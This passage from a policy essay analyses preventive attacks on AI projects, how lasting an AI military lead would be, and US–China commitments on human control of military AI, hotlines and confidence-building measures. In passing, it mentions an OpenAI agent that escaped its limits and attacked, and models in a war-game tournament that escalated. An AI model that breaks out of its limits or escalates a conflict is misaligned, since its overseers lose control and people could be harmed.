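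An attack on an AI project could backfire in the same way, and perhaps sooner. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but engineers can keep copies of the software elsewhere and will remember how they made it. If B resumed work in several smaller, hidden data centres, A would have used its best chance to stop the project and would know less about it than before.

The Chinese case is closer to an AI race between great powers. In July 1963 President Kennedy had Averell Harriman sound out Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about stopping China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. Using American records, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe a State Department study which concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. A month before China's test, President Johnson's advisers decided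 against an unprovoked attack. In Fearon's terms, they expected a shift in power too small to justify the losses from a war.

Leaders' fears also depend on who is getting stronger. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country they had fought before, a highly autocratic country, or one whose foreign policy differed sharply from their own. All three were true of China from the American point of view in 1964, and the United States did not attack, so these conditions make an attack more likely but not certain.

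None of the three countries bombed in these attacks could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both could, which is a strong reason to expect more caution over AI. Iran's case is less reassuring about weaker states, because the 2025 strikes set back its nuclear programme without settling the dispute, and the United States was fighting Iran again by the end of February 2026. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was attacking commercial sites during a war, not trying to stop a rival's superintelligence, but the attacks show that an ordinary armed force can reach such buildings.

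### Would an AI lead be large, visible and lasting?

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state. In his Perry World House chapter, he argues that an AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by enabling a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. He also cites a colleague's suggestion that states worried about their missile submarines being tracked at sea could keep them in lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

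Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might overcome some of these defences by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by stopping missiles in flight. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, says AI combined with other technologies can already track many moving targets that were once safe. Fearon has the better argument about confidence, because a government has to believe it can find almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons before it risks its own cities by attacking. But he concedes that a race to restore secure forces during the period of adjustment would also be dangerous.

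His argument is weaker for marginal territory, which he writes that AI might still help a state take. A strait could count as marginal, and B's AI could cut A's chances there from 60 to 20 per cent without threatening A's survival. A would then have a weak motive for a preventive attack, since it would be risking nuclear war over the strait.

It is just as doubtful that a rival could see the stronger AI coming. CNAS notes that AGI might emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival. Writing for Perry World House, Kreps argues that this ambiguous period is the most dangerous one, because rivals cannot count AI the way they count missiles, and that faster progress would be safer if rivals could observe it. Openness would help governments that misjudge each other's strength. But in the example of the strait, A and B agree about their chances, and A attacks because it can see the shift in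 power coming. Openness prevents that war only if it comes early enough for B to stop, or if it shows A that the shift will be small.

A military lead may not last. Bracken argues that rivals soon copy an advantage or find something better, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a lead in AI could last if the AI began to improve itself, since the leader might then pull further ahead each month.

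A short lead can tempt the leader to attack before it runs out. Suppose B's AI gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning a war next year, and A catches up the year after. B can expect 0.8 × 1,000 − 100 = 700 from attacking next year. The best it can get from peace is the whole strait for that year and half of it afterwards, which is worth 550. B would therefore attack while it was ahead, and A, foreseeing this, would have a reason to attack first. B would no longer gain by attacking if its losses from war exceeded 250. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years as the only nuclear power, though its arsenal was small at first and its public was tired after a world war.

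## Which agreements and safeguards could stop the escalation?

The United States and China have agreed that people, rather than AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also promised a channel for AI incidents, but they have no agreement on military AI that either side could check. Rules about what ships and drones may do would probably be easier to enforce than rules about what software may decide, because each side can watch the other's ships.

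### Limits on transfer

A government can try to stop escalation before it starts by keeping powerful AI away from a rival. The United States does this mainly by restricting access to chips, which are harder to copy than software. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced one China can buy with a licence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

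Smugglers can get around export controls on chips, and China can build its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind. The controls can also make a conflict more likely. If state A already has stronger AI, keeping chips from state B prolongs the gap that frightens B. State A could narrow the gap by sharing its AI, but few governments would strengthen a rival's military to reassure it.

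The two governments have more of a shared interest in keeping powerful AI from armed groups and criminals. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that in September he named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as a possible topic for later talks. Keeping models from non-state actors is probably the most achievable limit on transfer, since neither state would give up anything it could use against the other. But it would work only for models kept on a company's own servers, not for open-weight ones.

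### What Washington and Beijing have said about delegation

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by mid-2026. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration.

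Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart AI talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, took charge of the talks. They held a first session in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting.

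| Meeting | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI", and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "AI", a channel for "AI incidents", and a statement that AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: no major military operation without a human being involved | Xi: the two sides should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

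*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September texts, which are nearly identical apart from one term. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry said it respected "the US side's wording".

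The name hardly matters, but the episode is a reason to be cautious about the much more important American claim about Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the official Chinese account, in which Xi's remarks on AI do not mention military action. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared, and no American text on military AI seems to have followed by early December. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. For now it rests on Bessent's description of a conversation,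 and the two governments have not confirmed it as a joint commitment.

Bessent's wording leaves the rule unclear. In one version, he said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover every target that A's system picks in the strait. His other version covers only the launch of a major operation, so A's president could order a naval campaign, let the AI choose every ship to sink, and still comply. Xi's formula isn't limited to major operations, but it doesn't define control, so B could claim to follow it with almost any system that has an off switch.

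The Lima statement is clearer, partly because it requires very little of a government whose submarines are safe at sea. It also doesn't cover warnings, target lists or conventional weapons, where delegating to AI is more tempting.

### A shared definition of human control

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed more precise rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises their proposals.

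Sisson would allow only humans to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and control or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy.

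Their rules would help only partly in the earlier example, where A's AI recommends striking a bunker that also serves B's nuclear forces. A's officers approved that strike, so both proposals would have allowed it. A ban on all attacks on such systems would protect B better, but A would probably refuse it because B could then shelter ordinary naval headquarters by putting a nuclear radio in each. A rule about who may start an attack also can't restrain an agent that escapes its limits, as OpenAI's did in July, although it might push governments to contain their agents better.

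Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. A shared definition may be the hardest part to get, because vague terms make it easier for governments to announce an agreement. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, describes a similar case from the May summit, where both countries adopted the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. She calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". In a crisis, however, one country might believe that the other had broken a promise the other never thought it had made.

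### Checking whether a person really decides

Suppose A and B agree that an officer must understand and approve each attack. A's officers could still approve attacks out of habit, without understanding them, so A would have to test them by planting bad recommendations and counting the refusals. An officer who would wrongly approve one in ten bad recommendations has about a 5 per cent chance (0.9²⁹) of refusing 29 in a row. So 29 straight refusals are fairly good evidence that the officer's error rate is below one in ten, at least in calm conditions and for the kinds of error A planted.

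B would learn little from this, because A could warn its officers about the test or report only the good results. Inspecting the software is not much better, because A could show B a program that requires approval before every shot and install a different one overnight. Missile launchers are easier to verify, since inspectors can count them and recount them the next year. Inspecting the software would also show B how A's system chooses targets and how to fool it.

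Inspectors could more easily check a physical barrier, such as a firing circuit that only a person can close by hand. They could confirm that a person has to act, but not that the person thinks first. A navy would refuse to put such a switch on its anti-missile guns, because they may have only seconds to fire.

Without good verification, either side may fear that restraint helps the other. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who directs a research institute on technology and cybersecurity in Beijing, compares the AI competition between China and the United States to a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country will pause alone, she argues, because it fears losing the initiative in areas that include military AI. She proposes modest remedies, such as warnings about risks, notification of incidents, and red lines for dangerous behaviour. These measures could be enough in an assurance game, where each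 country prefers restraint if the other also shows it, but in a true prisoner's dilemma they would need to include a penalty for breaking them.

Bessent says competition has nothing to do with the understanding on military operations. That may be true of decisions to start a war, which leaders want to keep for themselves anyway, but it is much less plausible for target selection, where a faster rival gains an immediate advantage.

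### The United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia opposed, but its resolutions are not binding. Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but they look almost certain to miss that deadline.

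The UN talks have the same trouble with definitions as the talks between Washington and Beijing. In a 2022 paper, China proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves. A weapon apparently has to meet all five conditions, so the ban would allow a lethal drone that its operator can recall, as well as most of the systems that could start a fight in the strait.

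Progress on nuclear command has been even slower. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. States without nuclear weapons can use such votes to put pressure on those that have them, but they can't force them to keep AI out of their warning centres. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control.

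### Confidence-building measures

Even if A and B can't limit what their AI systems decide, they can make it less likely that one misreads the other. Erica Lonergan argues for this approach in War on the Rocks (2026). She would judge the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more open with each other and reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. She thinks they make little sense as arms control, since they restrict no technology and nobody can enforce them.

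Her case for confidence-building measures rests partly on the poor prospects for arms control treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in replacing it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen but set no date and announced no arms control talks. AI is harder to limit than missiles because it has so many civilian uses, cheating is hard to detect, and nobody yet knows how large its military advantages will be. Confidence-building measures require only that both sides want to avoid a war by mistake.

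The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misjudging its actions. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

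The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement may be the best model for the strait. It required American and Soviet ships to signal their manoeuvres and not to aim their weapons at each other in mock attacks. A and B could agree to keep their uncrewed boats at least 500 metres from the other side's ships, with their targeting radars off and a light that marks them as uncrewed. B could check this without seeing A's code, because its own crews can see whether a boat keeps its distance. A would still decide how much authority to give its AI, but it would have to build an AI that follows these rules.

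Uncrewed boats may need such rules more than crewed ships did. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) says that a human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can ignore it when it no longer fits the situation. The report said that even the most advanced AI could not understand guidance that broad. Today's language models can interpret that order, so this part of the argument is out of date. But a model that understands an order may still escalate, as the models in Payne's tournament did, and many military systems only follow fixed rules.

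Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Lonergan also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself, and she doesn't expect such measures to deter an aggressor. A ruler who wants the strait will break the rules about boats when it suits him. The rules still help B, because if A suddenly breaks rules it has kept for years, B gets an early warning.

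### Who answers the hotline

Several US–China channels already exist, but they have failed when needed. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had drifted over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. An unanswered call can do more harm than having no hotline, because the caller may take the silence as a sign of guilt.

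US and Chinese defence officials are working on crisis communication separately from the AI dialogue. A working group on crisis communication and prevention met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two governments had promised in September to finish a memorandum on the subject quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement, and officials well below ministerial rank led the two delegations.

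It isn't yet clear who will run the AI incident channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, under a treasury secretary and a vice premier. If the channel is too, a report that one country's software has entered the other's missile warning network could go to people who normally discuss tariffs. A dispute over chips could also shut the channel down. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, China's Commerce Ministry was already threatening countermeasures against the latest American chip rules.

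Even a call that the right person answers may not help much, because a denial alone proves little. Take the earlier example in which A destroys the shared bunker and B puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 43 per cent. If A would telephone to deny it in either case, B's estimate stays at 43. Now suppose A also announces that it will stop all strikes for a day, and B's radars confirm that it has. If A would do this 80 per cent of the time when it plans no nuclear attack, and 20 per cent of the time when it does plan one, B's estimate falls to

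(0.43 × 0.2) ÷ (0.43 × 0.2 + 0.57 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

or 16 per cent, which is below even the lower launch threshold of 30 per cent. The call matters because it tells B what to look for.

Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. If leaders approved those three messages in advance, a duty officer could send one within minutes, which would avoid the delay that Freeman describes. The officer would often have to say that the operation was still under investigation, because a navy might be as slow as OpenAI was to recognise an attack by its own agents.
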